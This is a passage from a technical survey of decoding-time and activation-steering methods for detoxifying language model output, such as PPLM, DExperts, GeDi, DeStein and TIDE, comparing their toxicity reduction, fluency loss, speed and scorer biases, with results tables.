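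Sabadin and colleagues' 2026 test also included three guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a request or reply is safe, and a classifier trained specifically on toxicity. The table gives the results for English. The last column shows how often a system gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one; guessing would give 0.5. The lexicon and the human raters give no scores, so their figures are the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences.

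| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed | Ability to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| Individual human raters | | | 0.99 |

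The toxicity classifier is the closest to those used in decoding-time controls, and it did little better than guessing. The larger guard models were much better at telling the sentences apart, but the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard still flagged a quarter of the harmless ones, and PolyGuard flagged more than half. These false alarms may have occurred partly because the guard models are built to judge chatbot requests under a broad safety policy, not to recognise hate speech. Two of the paper's three authors also work for a company that builds moderation software.

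Across nine of the eleven languages tested, including English, the average score for telling the sentences apart rose from 0.65 with the smallest guard model to 0.81 with each of the larger ones. The improvement didn't extend to Arabic or to Hindi written with Latin letters, where no guard model scored above 0.59.

General-purpose language models can also act as moderators, but their error rates vary widely. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several on a mixture of seven safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, released in 2024, flagged 85% of harmless items, including a person's statement about themselves. The newer GPT-5.4-mini flagged 9.7% of harmless items but missed 19.4% of harmful ones.

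These tests mostly concern text about minorities rather than text in their dialects. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how 17 reward models handle dialect. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. When the researchers used software to translate questions and answers into African-American English, the models' agreement with the preferred answers fell by an average of four percentage points. All 17 models also gave higher average scores to the mainstream versions of the answers.

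The translations may have caused much of this. In an earlier evaluation, speakers of the dialect rated the software's output only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs in which the African-American text came from real speakers and writers, only six of the 17 models preferred the mainstream version on average, while nine preferred the African-American one. The bias in these reward models therefore seems less uniform than the results on translated text suggest.

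## What the controls do to fluency and quality

Crowdworkers in Xu and colleagues' test found most steered text less fluent than ordinary GPT-2 output. Other tests found no loss, and one found a small gain. The results differ partly because the effect depends on the method and how strongly it steers the text, and partly because perplexity, the usual measure of fluency, can miss a loss that readers notice or show one that they don't.

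### How steering damages text

A control changes each token's probability according to how toxic the token seems, regardless of how well it fits the sentence. If the adjustment is weak, the base model's probabilities still determine the choice among acceptable words, but a strong adjustment can make a word that fits badly become the most likely choice. In the referee example, DExperts multiplied the probability of "fair" by 361. A factor that large would raise a token with a probability of one in a thousand above a neutral token with a probability of one in three.

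A strong push can also put nearly all the probability on a few tokens. GeDi gave "fair" a probability of 98.5% in the same example, and text tends to be repetitive when every choice is that certain. For example, when Dathathri and colleagues used PPLM to steer a text about pizza towards the topic of space, at two or three times their usual step size, the output included "seating space with space to accommodate two additional space spaces".

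One bad token also affects what follows. The base model predicts each token from the text so far, so an odd word makes another more likely. PPLM also affects later tokens through its changes to the key-value cache, which carry over from token to token.

These errors are more likely to start somewhere in a longer text. If steering makes 1% of tokens odd, about 18% of 20-token texts will contain at least one odd token, compared with 92% of 256-token texts. The standard toxicity test generates only 20 tokens, so it may understate the damage to longer passages.

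### What perplexity missed in PPLM's own test

Dathathri and colleagues asked people to rate the fluency of individual texts from 1 to 5. They also measured each text's perplexity with the original GPT, the predecessor of the model that wrote them. The table shows the results for steering towards positive or negative sentiment, with 90 texts per method.

| Method | Human fluency rating | Perplexity |
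|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| GPT-2 with reranking | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| Gradient updates | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| Gradient updates with reranking | 3.29 | 46.6 |

The gradient updates alone lowered the fluency rating by 0.75 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. Perplexity barely changed, and the differences are all small enough to be chance. It was highest for the reranked PPLM texts, even though people rated them half a point above the PPLM texts without reranking.

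Odd words raise perplexity and repetition lowers it, so the two kinds of damage may have cancelled out. The results for topic control fit this explanation. When PPLM steered towards religion, perplexity fell from 44.0 to 36.4, which would normally suggest better text, but the human rating fell from 3.66 to 3.20.

Perplexity can also exaggerate a loss of fluency. Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had trained to write positive text. That version's perplexity was 217, more than four times that of reranked PPLM, yet people rated its fluency only 0.37 points lower, which is half the size of the gap that perplexity did not reveal.

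Fluency ratings shift from one round of evaluation to the next. Reranked PPLM scored 3.29 in the test above but 3.75 when the researchers compared it with weighted decoding, apparently using the same texts. The ratings are therefore comparable only within a round, not across rounds or papers.

Reranking recovered part of the loss, probably partly because it discarded the most repetitive samples. It also helped plain GPT-2 slightly, so the fairest comparison is between the two reranked versions, where PPLM was still 0.36 points behind. Reranking recovered less in another experiment, where PPLM imitated clickbait headlines. The gradient updates lowered fluency from 3.46 to 2.85, and reranking raised it only to 2.97.

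PPLM's effect on fluency also varied between topics, even when control strength and other settings were identical. Fluency fell from 3.63 to 3.08 for texts about space but rose slightly, from 3.61 to 3.67, for texts about the military.

Fluency results for the detoxification test were not published. The test used neither reranking nor the repetition check, so the row for gradient updates alone is the closest guide. Fluency may have fallen by less than 0.75, because the toxicity settings were somewhat gentler than the sentiment settings, with a smaller step size and slightly more weight on the original distribution.

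### GeDi and DExperts: high perplexity, little visible loss

Liu and colleagues measured the perplexity of detoxified text with GPT-2 XL, a larger model than the GPT-2 Large they were steering.

| Method | Perplexity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 25.45 | 0.520 |
| Further pretraining on non-toxic text | 31.21 | 0.360 |
| DExperts, large guides | 32.41 | 0.128 |
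| DExperts, medium guides | 32.51 | 0.125 |
| PPLM | 32.58 | 0.518 |
| DExperts, small guides | 38.20 | 0.118 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 52.02 | 0.191 |
| GeDi | 60.03 | 0.217 |

PPLM and DExperts with large guides had almost the same perplexity, but only DExperts made the text much less toxic. Further pretraining raised perplexity nearly as much as DExperts did while removing less toxicity.

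Some of these increases may occur even when the text is still fluent. Suppose a prompt ends with "he's so full of", and the base model gives an obscenity a probability of 0.80, "himself" 0.15 and "energy" 0.05. If a control removes the obscenity and leaves the other two in proportion, the base model's perplexity on the next word rises from 1.85 to 8.8. Both remaining words are good English, but the base model gives them low probabilities because it was trained on ordinary web text, where the obscenity is the more likely word. Any method that removes predictable abuse will look less fluent by this measure.

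Human raters rated DExperts as fluent as unsteered GPT-2 overall, although perplexity was 27% higher with DExperts. Liu and colleagues showed them pairs of continuations, one from DExperts with large guides and one from GPT-2, and asked which was more fluent or whether they were equal. Three people judged each of the 240 pairs, so the test could have missed a difference of a few percentage points but not a large one.

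The version without an expert had higher perplexity, probably because it had nothing to cancel the comment style that the anti-expert learned. Its continuations were also less varied, with a ratio of distinct three-word sequences to length of 0.73, compared with 0.85 for GPT-2.

GeDi's perplexity is the hardest to interpret. It was more than twice that of unsteered GPT-2, but in Krause and colleagues' own test, human raters scored GPT-2 XL's linguistic quality slightly higher with GeDi (3.44 out of 4) than without it (3.23). The difference was on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Krause and colleagues had told the raters to judge quality separately from toxicity.

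The two tests chose tokens differently. In their 2020 preprint, Krause and colleagues always took the most likely token, with and without steering, because GeDi concentrates probability on fewer tokens. This tends to improve quality and reduce variety, so random sampling would have given GeDi an unfair advantage. An unlikely token could therefore appear only if steering made it the most likely one. Liu and colleagues sampled at random from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, so a token could also appear if steering made it more likely without ranking it first.

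A repetition penalty may account for more of the gap. Always choosing the most likely token tends to produce loops, so Krause and colleagues lowered the probability of words that had already appeared. Liu and colleagues kept this penalty for GeDi, following the recommended settings, but list no effective penalty for the other methods. At those settings, if the token with the highest logit is a repeat, its logit drops from 10 to 10/1.2 = 8.33, which makes it about five times less likely relative to unused tokens. The penalty also applies to words such as "the" and "of", and text that avoids them is harder to predict. As expected with such a penalty, GeDi's continuations also had the highest share of distinct words in the toxicity test. A run of GeDi without the penalty would have shown how much of the 60.03 came from steering.

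Even so, the penalty may not explain everything that readers noticed. In Liu and colleagues' sentiment experiment, human raters judged GeDi's text much less fluent and less on topic than DExperts' when both methods steered positive prompts toward negative text. GeDi's perplexity was also worse, at 84 compared with 46 for DExperts. GeDi can write text as good as GPT-2's when it always picks the most likely token, but it seems to lose more quality than DExperts under random sampling with the recommended settings.

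In the same experiment, PPLM's mean perplexity was 142 when it steered towards positive text and 182 towards negative, compared with 29 for GPT-2. Liu and colleagues traced this to occasional continuations with extremely high perplexity. For example, if 99 out of 100 continuations had a perplexity of 32, a single one at about 11,000 would raise the mean to 142. A user would then see mostly normal text with occasional gibberish. The median and the share of failed texts would describe this better than the mean.

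Control strength has a more gradual effect in DExperts. Liu and colleagues varied α, which sets the control strength, between 1.0 and 2.2 on 1,000 prompts and found that toxicity fell and perplexity rose smoothly as α increased. They chose 2.0 for their main test after seeing these results. For sentiment they went up to 3.4 and settled on 3.2, because beyond that point each further gain in control reduced fluency more. A user who needs only mild steering can therefore use a lower α and keep more fluency.

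### Three methods on one model

Welbl and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this period, covering toxicity, text quality and the range of text a model could handle. Their 1.4-billion-parameter base model was trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. A word filter had removed many pages from C4, so only 0.6% of its documents scored as toxic, compared with 4.3% for GPT-2's training data. The model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was still 0.44, not much below GPT-2's 0.48.

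They tested three ways of reducing toxicity, alone and in combination:

- Training-data filtering removed documents above a chosen Perspective score and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
- Output filtering generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity. If none qualified, it returned the one with the lowest score.
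- PPLM used 15 updates per token and a step size of 15, compared with 0.02 for GPT-2, another sign that its settings don't transfer between models.

The table shows the toxicity probability over 25 continuations and the average human ratings of text quality, where 1 is best. The row for training-data filtering uses the strictest threshold.

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Comprehensible | Consistent with prompt | Grammatical |
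|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Training-data filtering | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Output filtering | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

In this study, PPLM cut the probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts by about two fifths, the same proportion as in Krause and colleagues' 2021 test. Dathathri, who led the work on PPLM, was also one of the researchers on this study. PPLM therefore appears to work on non-toxic prompts when well tuned, and Liu and colleagues' finding of almost no effect now looks like the exception.

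In 2021, output filtering was a simpler way to get less toxic text than PPLM, and it worked much better with far less computation. Filtering takes at most four forward passes of the base model for each token of the returned text, plus running the classifier on the finished continuations. By the earlier formula, PPLM with 15 updates takes about as much computation as 62 forward passes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradients, because the filter used a full BERT classifier trained on Civil Comments, while PPLM used a single linear layer trained on Wikipedia comments.

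None of the methods noticeably lowered the quality ratings, but the ratings were coarse. Raters could answer only "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to each question, and nearly everything scored close to the maximum. Such a scale can identify gibberish but can't distinguish good writing from mediocre writing. The researchers also cut each text after its last complete sentence, which removed fragments.

PPLM sometimes degenerates into repetition, so Welbl and colleagues removed its most repetitive texts before the raters saw them. They don't report how many they removed. PPLM's 0.98 rating for grammar therefore leaves out its worst failures. An operator could also filter out repetitive texts and generate replacements, but this would make PPLM even slower.

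### When the toxicity score stops working

Human raters confirmed that all three methods reduced toxicity. At least three people judged each of 300 continuations per system, and their average toxicity ratings broadly matched Perspective's scores.

Human raters and Perspective disagreed about the texts that still scored high after detoxification. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, human toxicity ratings fell close to zero as the controls became stronger, while the average Perspective score stayed around 0.85, according to a summary by Welbl and colleagues. One passage about learning to play the double bass scored 0.95. Once a control has removed most of the real abuse, false positives make up a growing share of the texts that still score high.

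Many of these false alarms involved text that mentioned minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's texts that scored above 0.5, but in 30.2% of such texts after the strictest training-data filtering. One of the researchers read 50 continuations that contained identity terms like this and had been flagged as toxic, and judged 34% to be toxic, 32% to be false alarms and the rest unclear.

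The lowest figures in the table are therefore hard to interpret. A drop in toxicity probability from 0.05 to 0.01 may mean that a control has removed more abuse, or only that it has removed harmless text that Perspective wrongly scores as toxic. In the second case, further steering would reduce quality and coverage without making the text safer.

### Fluent text about fewer subjects

A model can write good sentences and still have lost the ability to write about some subjects. Welbl and colleagues tested for this by measuring how well their models predicted human-written text, using the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity). They applied this test to training-data filtering and, in one case, output filtering, but not to PPLM.

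On ordinary web text, the strictest training-data filtering raised the loss from 2.37 to 2.66 (a perplexity increase from 10.7 to 14.3). A model with 417 million parameters and unfiltered training data did slightly better, at 2.62. Filtering therefore reduced predictive ability about as much as removing more than two thirds of the parameters. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use a long passage to predict its last word, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the smaller model's 41.9%.

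Part of this loss was intended, since a model that rarely saw abuse should be bad at predicting it. The loss rose by 0.90 on the most toxic documents but by only 0.17 on the least toxic. The smaller increase is harder to justify, because the model was supposed to learn from documents like those. Some of the increase may come from training on fewer documents. Training another model on a random 22% of the documents would have separated this effect from that of removing toxic ones, but Welbl and colleagues report no such experiment.

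Filtering the training data also made toxicity harder to control with PPLM. When the toxicity classifier was built on the filtered model's hidden states, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.78 to 0.73. A model trained on little abusive text seems to represent toxicity less clearly, which could weaken any control that relies on that representation.

Filtering reduced coverage unevenly. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. Among four ethnic groups, the standard model was best at predicting sentences about Hispanic Americans, and filtering damaged those predictions the most. Filtering therefore created some gaps that the original model didn't have. It also widened an existing gap between dialects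 by raising the loss more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, as Xu and colleagues had found with other methods.

As measured by Perspective, the standard model had a toxicity probability of 0.72 after tweets in African-American English and 0.59 after White-aligned ones, and the filtered model had 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters found no clear difference between the dialects for either model. They judged only 100 continuations per combination of model and dialect, so they could have missed a moderate difference, but the result fits the earlier evidence that Perspective overrates toxicity in African-American English.

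Predictive loss can also miss a severe bias, as Welbl and colleagues proved for output filtering. Suppose a filter accepts every text it considers harmless and accepts any other text with probability ε. For a document of n tokens, the filter can raise the loss per token by at most

−ln(ε) / n

A badly biased filter might treat every text about female actors as toxic and accept only one in 100 million of them. The system would then almost never write about a female actor, but measured by perplexity the decline would be mild. For a document of 100 tokens, the loss would rise by at most 18.4/100 = 0.184 per token, which raises perplexity by at most about 20%. The bound is small because the filter rejects the document once, and the calculation averages that single penalty over all 100 tokens.

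Welbl and colleagues found that choosing the best of four continuations raised the loss by no more than 0.13 for any gender or ethnic group they tested, and by similar amounts across groups. Because of the bound, they don't treat this as evidence that output filtering is fair. A better test would be to count how often the filtered system writes about each group and have people read the results.

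## Steering without a separately trained classifier, 2021 to 2026

Web text contains both abuse and people calling that abuse racist, rude or threatening, so a language model trained on it learns something about toxicity without labelled examples. Since 2021, several groups have tried to use this knowledge to steer models instead of training a separate network. Most of their methods still rely on labels or a trained scorer at some stage, although the papers often present them as needing no extra training or auxiliary model.

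### Self-debiasing: prompting the model for abuse

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, used a prompt to find out which words the model associates with abuse. At each step, their program runs the base model on the text so far, x, and again on the same text after an introduction such as "The following text contains a threat". A word that becomes more likely after the introduction is probably part of a threat, so the program scales it down:

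Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | introduction, x)

steered(w) ∝ p(w | x) · e^(λ·Δ(w)) if Δ(w) is negative, and ∝ p(w | x) otherwise

Here λ (lambda) is the control strength. In the referee example, suppose an introduction announcing rude language changes the probabilities to 0.20 for "fair", 0.30 for "loud" and 0.50 for "idiot". Only "idiot" becomes more likely, by 0.30. With λ at 10, the program multiplies the word's original probability by e^−3, or about 0.05, and after rescaling it falls from 20% to 1.2%. "Loud" rises from 30% to 37%, whereas DExperts cut it to 2.6%.

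Because Δ is a difference rather than a ratio, the method barely suppresses rare words, even when they become much more likely. An insult whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 is ten times as likely, but Δ is only −0.009, so a λ of 10 scales it down by just 9%. The method is also weak when an abusive word is already very likely. A word with a probability of 0.97 can gain at most 0.03, so the same λ scales it down by no more than 26%. This may explain why, in one of the paper's examples, GPT-2 XL repeated the same death threat with and without the control.

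Schick and colleagues give three reasons for prompting for abusive text and steering away from it, rather than prompting for harmless text. Language models of the time handled negation badly. Prompting for abuse also makes it easy to steer away from several kinds at once, because the program can run a separate introduction for each kind and reduce a word's probability according to the largest rise it finds. Most importantly, in their view, people rarely write "The following text is not racist" before text unrelated to race, so that prompt would make the model more likely to write about race.

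The method was tested on 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke highly toxic text, steering GPT-2 XL away from six kinds of abuse at once.

| Control strength λ | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| 10 | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| 50 | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| 100 | 29.5% | 21.4 |

A list of 403 banned words did about as well as the weakest setting, with 44.5%. At the strongest setting, human raters judged 19.7% of continuations toxic, compared with 39.0% without the control, and found the steered text slightly more fluent. The program chose continuations by beam search, which looks for the most probable text instead of drawing words at random. Random sampling would make rare insults more likely to appear, and the method hardly affects them.

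Each introduction adds a forward pass of the full base model and another key-value cache. One introduction doubles the computation, and the six in this test require seven passes per token. A GPU can run the passes in parallel, but each takes more computation as the base model grows, unlike a pass through the small guides of DExperts. However, the method needs only next-token probabilities and a written description of the unwanted text.

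### Fixed directions in the internal state

PPLM uses gradients to compute a new change to the model's internal state for every token. Activation steering computes a single vector before generation starts and adds it at every token. This works to the extent that toxic and non-toxic text differ along a roughly constant direction in the model's internal state.

An early version for toxicity, Leong and colleagues' Self-Detoxify (2023), still found its direction during generation by comparing the effects of a positive and a negative prompt. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DESTEIN*, moved this work to a preparation stage:

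1. GPT-2 Large wrote 10,000 texts, and the researchers kept the 500 that Perspective scored as most toxic.
2. GPT-4 rewrote each one politely, with the same meaning.
3. The researchers kept pairs whose two versions were about equally probable, so that the direction wouldn't reflect fluency.
4. They ran a sample of pairs through the model and averaged the differences in its internal state.

They measured these differences in the attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. During generation, the program changes each head's output h to

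h + α · a · z

where z is the average difference for that head and α is the control strength. The factor a is the accuracy of a small linear classifier that Li and colleagues trained to tell toxic from non-toxic text using that head's output alone. Heads that carry little information about toxicity therefore get a smaller push. The paper describes the method as working without auxiliary models, and none runs during generation. But the preparation used Perspective, GPT-4 and one trained classifier for each of GPT-2 Large's 720 heads.

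| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.557 | 0.567 | 27.3 | |
| GeDi | 0.416 | 0.314 | 67.6 | not reported |
| Self-Detoxify | 0.360 | 0.235 | 40.7 | 73% |
| DExperts | 0.270 | 0.089 | 74.4 | 246% |
| DeStein | 0.203 | 0.061 | 37.8 | 14% |

DeStein had the lowest toxicity and the smallest slowdown. Its lead in fluency over DExperts is less certain, because DExperts' perplexity of 74.4 in this comparison is more than twice what Liu and colleagues measured for it with large guides.

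Even the 14% delay is probably avoidable. The method adds about 46,000 numbers per token in a model with 774 million parameters, so most of the delay must come from the program rather than the arithmetic. If the vector is the same at every position, a developer could build it into the constants that each layer already adds to its output. This would add no delay but would change the model's stored parameters.

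The method also reduced toxicity in larger models, but made their text less fluent to varying degrees. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, toxicity probability fell from 0.55 to 0.17, while perplexity rose from 17.7 to 29.2. For the 13-billion-parameter version, toxicity probability fell from 0.56 to 0.19, and perplexity rose less, from 17.0 to 20.3.

Steering all text in the same way also affects harmless text. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tried to limit this by steering only tokens that activated a toxic feature above a threshold. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many separate features. In another version, which steers all text with a single feature, they tried the features one at a time and reported the one that reduced toxicity most, a choice that required toxicity scores.

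*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) removes directions from the final hidden state instead of adding one. The method collects the gradients of toxic tokens in advance, finds the few directions that account for most of them, and subtracts the hidden state's component along those directions. Generation needs no gradients, but someone has to decide beforehand which tokens count as toxic.

### DSCD: comparing the model's own layers

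Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, took the comparison from a single run of the model. Normally, only the last layer's hidden state goes through the output step that produces next-token probabilities. Applying the same step to an earlier layer gives an early guess at the next token. DSCD combines the guesses of four layers:

- E is the last layer, which gives the model's usual prediction.
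- T, the "toxic layer", is the one whose hidden states differ most between a safe and an unsafe answer.
- S, the "safety layer", is the one whose guess differs most from T's.
- H, the "hallucination layer", is the one whose guess differs most from E's.

The method builds a toxic prediction from three of them and divides the usual prediction by it:

q_B(w) = q_H(w) − q_S(w) + q_T(w)

steered(w) ∝ q_E(w) / q_B(w)

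Only words at least a tenth as probable as the top word remain candidates. In the referee example, suppose the early guesses give q_B values of 0.14 for "fair", 0.28 for "loud" and 0.58 for "idiot". Dividing the usual probabilities by these values and rescaling reduces "idiot" from 20% to 7%.

The rules for choosing the layers don't justify their labels. The method picks S because its guess is unlike T's, but that doesn't make the guess safe. The formula can also give a negative probability. If S gives a word a probability of 0.5 while H and T each give it 0.2, q_B is −0.1. Elsewhere the paper describes subtracting logits, which would avoid this problem.

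DSCD has two modes. MODE-1 finds the toxic layer for each input, which requires both a safe and an unsafe answer to that input. MODE-2 reuses the layer that MODE-1 found most often, such as layer 28 of 32 for Llama 2, so it needs neither answer during generation.

Dong and colleagues tested DSCD on SafeEdit, a set of harmful questions combined with prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, so the results concern dangerous or hateful answers more than casual insults. The table shows the share of safe answers without and with MODE-2, averaged over five versions of the test. RoBERTa is a small classifier. The fluency score is based on short word sequences, and higher is better.

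| Model, 7 billion parameters | Safe according to RoBERTa | Safe according to GPT-4o | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 57.5% → 62.1% | 42.9% → 44.5% | 7.33 → 6.71 |
| Qwen2 | 42.1% → 56.3% | 36.7% → 42.0% | 7.82 → 7.00 |
| Mistral | 43.3% → 48.1% | not reported | 7.22 → 6.17 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, the improvement is only about a third as large as with RoBERTa. Dong and colleagues explain that RoBERTa mainly detects words from its training data and doesn't understand the text. GPT-4o's figures are therefore more reliable, and they suggest a small effect. Fluency fell for all three models, although the paper claims state-of-the-art fluency.

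The paper estimates the extra time at about 2.17% for models of this size, but its own timings vary far more. MODE-2 was 16% slower than the unsteered model for Qwen2 and 5% slower for Mistral. For a version of Llama 2 without safety training, it was 14% faster in one test and 6% slower in another. Time per token would be a better measure, because these are times per response and a control that shortens answers will look faster.

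Some overhead is unavoidable because every early guess multiplies a hidden state by an output matrix that covers the whole vocabulary. For Llama 2, this adds about 2% to the model's arithmetic for each extra layer used. Qwen2's vocabulary is nearly five times as large, which may be one reason for its longer delay. For both models, the overhead is far smaller than that of running two additional models.

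### Optimising the prompt's embeddings

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes TIDE, a method that adjusts the vectors representing the prompt's tokens until the model continues the prompt with less toxic text. TIDE doesn't change the model's layers or how it chooses tokens. When the researchers converted the adjusted vectors back to their nearest tokens, they always recovered the original prompt.

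Finding a good adjustment would normally take gradients, but TIDE estimates them by trial and error. Let X be the prompt's embeddings and Φ(X) the toxicity score of the continuation that the model writes from them. The program adds random noise U_i to the embeddings N times, generates a continuation each time and computes

g = (1/N) · Σ_i [ (Φ(X + μU_i) − Φ(X)) / μ ] · U_i

where μ sets the size of the noise. Noise that raised toxicity counts towards g, and noise that lowered it counts against. The program then moves X a fixed distance in the direction opposite to g. It repeats this until the continuation scores below 0.5, for up to ten rounds.

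TIDE gets its scores from Perspective, a classifier trained on labelled comments, which it queries throughout the search. The researchers thank the Perspective team for raising their usage limit. TIDE trains nothing new, and the paper's comparison of methods lists it as needing no learned auxiliary module, which is true only if Perspective doesn't count as one. After Perspective closes at the end of 2026, users will need another scorer.

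Each round of TIDE uses nine continuations for GPT-2 Large and 17 for Llama 3.1 8B. Difficult prompts take 3.2 rounds on average, so each requires about 29 scored continuations with GPT-2 Large and 54 with Llama. TIDE therefore takes roughly as many forward passes per token of finished text as PPLM, but it is much faster in practice because it needs no backward passes and can generate each round's continuations in one batch.

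The main test used 1,199 provocative prompts, with three continuations each. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, so low that the models nearly always chose the most likely token. The last column gives the time for RAD, which steers with a trained reward model.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Time per prompt | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.639 → 0.003 | 4.13 → 5.53 | 4.4 s | 0.6 s |
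| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.617 → 0.060 | 3.54 → 5.21 | 9.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.295 → 0.003 | 4.28 → 4.20 | 2.9 s | 1.2 s |

A few stubborn prompts account for much of the time. For Llama, half of the prompts took 3.25 seconds or less.

TIDE's low toxicity probabilities are partly a result of its stopping rule, because the search stops when Perspective scores a continuation below 0.5 and the test counts scores above 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore also graded the texts with Detoxify. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE's average maximum toxicity was 25% lower than RAD's according to Perspective, at similar perplexity, but only 6% lower according to Detoxify. Much of TIDE's advantage on that model seems to come from optimising for Perspective. Detoxify isn't fully independent of Perspective, since its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw, which develops Perspective.

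It is also unclear how much the estimated gradient contributes. A 12-token prompt for GPT-2 Large has 12 × 1,280 = 15,360 adjustable numbers, and the program tries only eight random directions per round. In theory, the cosine similarity between such an estimate and the true gradient is about √(8/15,360), or 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match. The search may therefore work mostly by trying many variations until one scores well. The researchers found that more samples don't consistently reduce toxicity, which fits this explanation. Comparing the method with a search that tries the same number of random changes and keeps the best would show whether the gradient helps.

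The same test gives some evidence of how older methods handle provocative prompts. On GPT-2 Large, DExperts lowered toxicity probability only to 0.562, while GeDi lowered it to 0.250 and DeStein to 0.062. DeStein also more than doubled perplexity, to 8.72.

### CausalDetox: choosing attention heads

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to fixed directions in *CausalDetox* and looked for a better way to choose which attention heads to change. A model with 8 billion parameters has about a thousand heads. The usual approach picks the heads from which a linear classifier can best predict toxicity, but a head can reflect toxicity without helping to produce it.

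Wang and colleagues instead rank heads by an estimated probability of necessity and sufficiency. For a feature of the model's internal state, this is the probability that the text would be toxic with the feature and non-toxic without it. No one can observe both outcomes for the same text, so they calculate an approximate lower bound. For each head, they fit a linear model that predicts a toxicity label from the head's output. They also give it 32 numbers that summarise what the heads have in common, such as the text's topic and style, which another trained network supplies. The program then shifts the output of the highest-ranked heads by

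α · σ · v

where v is the average difference between non-toxic and toxic text, σ is the usual spread of the head's output and α is the control strength.

The method depends on labelled pairs. Some came from ParaDetox, in which people rewrote toxic sentences politely. For the others, the language model Vicuna-13B wrote a toxic and a polite version of each sentence. The labels don't have to match the intended use exactly. On one dataset of implicit hate speech, directions learned from a different dataset reduced Llama 3's average toxicity from 0.299 to 0.216, about as much as directions learned from the hate speech dataset's own pairs.

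The table shows the main results on ParaDetox with α set to 5. Detoxify scored toxicity, GPT-4o-mini rated fluency from 0 to 2, and the last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Model | Heads changed | Average toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 0.475 → 0.364 | 13.0 → 13.4 | 1.47 → 1.37 | 51.4% → 46.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 36 | 0.456 → 0.381 | 12.2 → 12.9 | 1.97 → 1.97 | 75.0% → 71.5% |
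| Vicuna 7B | 18 | 0.387 → 0.348 | 12.9 → 13.9 | 1.78 → 1.78 | 46.0% → 40.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 0.310 → 0.248 | 9.4 → 10.5 | 1.83 → 1.70 | 64.3% → 59.7% |

At these settings the text stayed about as fluent as before, but the models' mathematics scores fell by 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points, a loss that a fluency test would not detect.

Stronger steering could make the text much less fluent. Changing 72 heads in Llama 3 with α at 10 reduced toxicity to 0.011, but fluency fell to 0.45. Changing 18 heads instead of 5 in Mistral, with α still at 5, raised perplexity to 71.8 and lowered fluency to 0.30. The same setting worked well for Vicuna, so how much steering is too much depends on the model.

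Wang and colleagues showed that the choice of heads matters, using a kind of control experiment that PPLM's detoxification test lacked. On another dataset, shifting randomly chosen heads lowered Llama 3's toxicity only from 0.250 to 0.245. Heads chosen by classifier accuracy lowered it to 0.204, and those chosen by the new ranking to 0.173.

In a second control, the researchers shuffled the non-toxic halves of the pairs and report that the benefit disappeared. This result is harder to accept. According to their formula, the direction is the average of the differences within pairs, which equals the non-toxic average minus the toxic average however the texts are paired. Shuffling shouldn't have changed the direction, so the experiment must have differed from its description.

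In a small human evaluation, two of the researchers rated 60 texts per system without knowing which system had written each one. The average toxicity rating fell from 0.240 to 0.184, equivalent to a drop from about 14 toxic texts in 60 to 11. A difference that small could easily be chance.

One table in the paper lists the extra time as under 1%, but measured latency doubled from 1.35 to 2.72 seconds per input. Adding a vector to 36 heads takes almost no arithmetic, so the delay probably comes from how the method was programmed, as with DeStein. A version that builds a separate direction for each prompt from similar examples added only another 0.02 seconds.

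### What takes the classifier's place

| Method | Labels or scores used in preparation | Trained scorer during generation | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-debiasing | None | No | Next-token probabilities |
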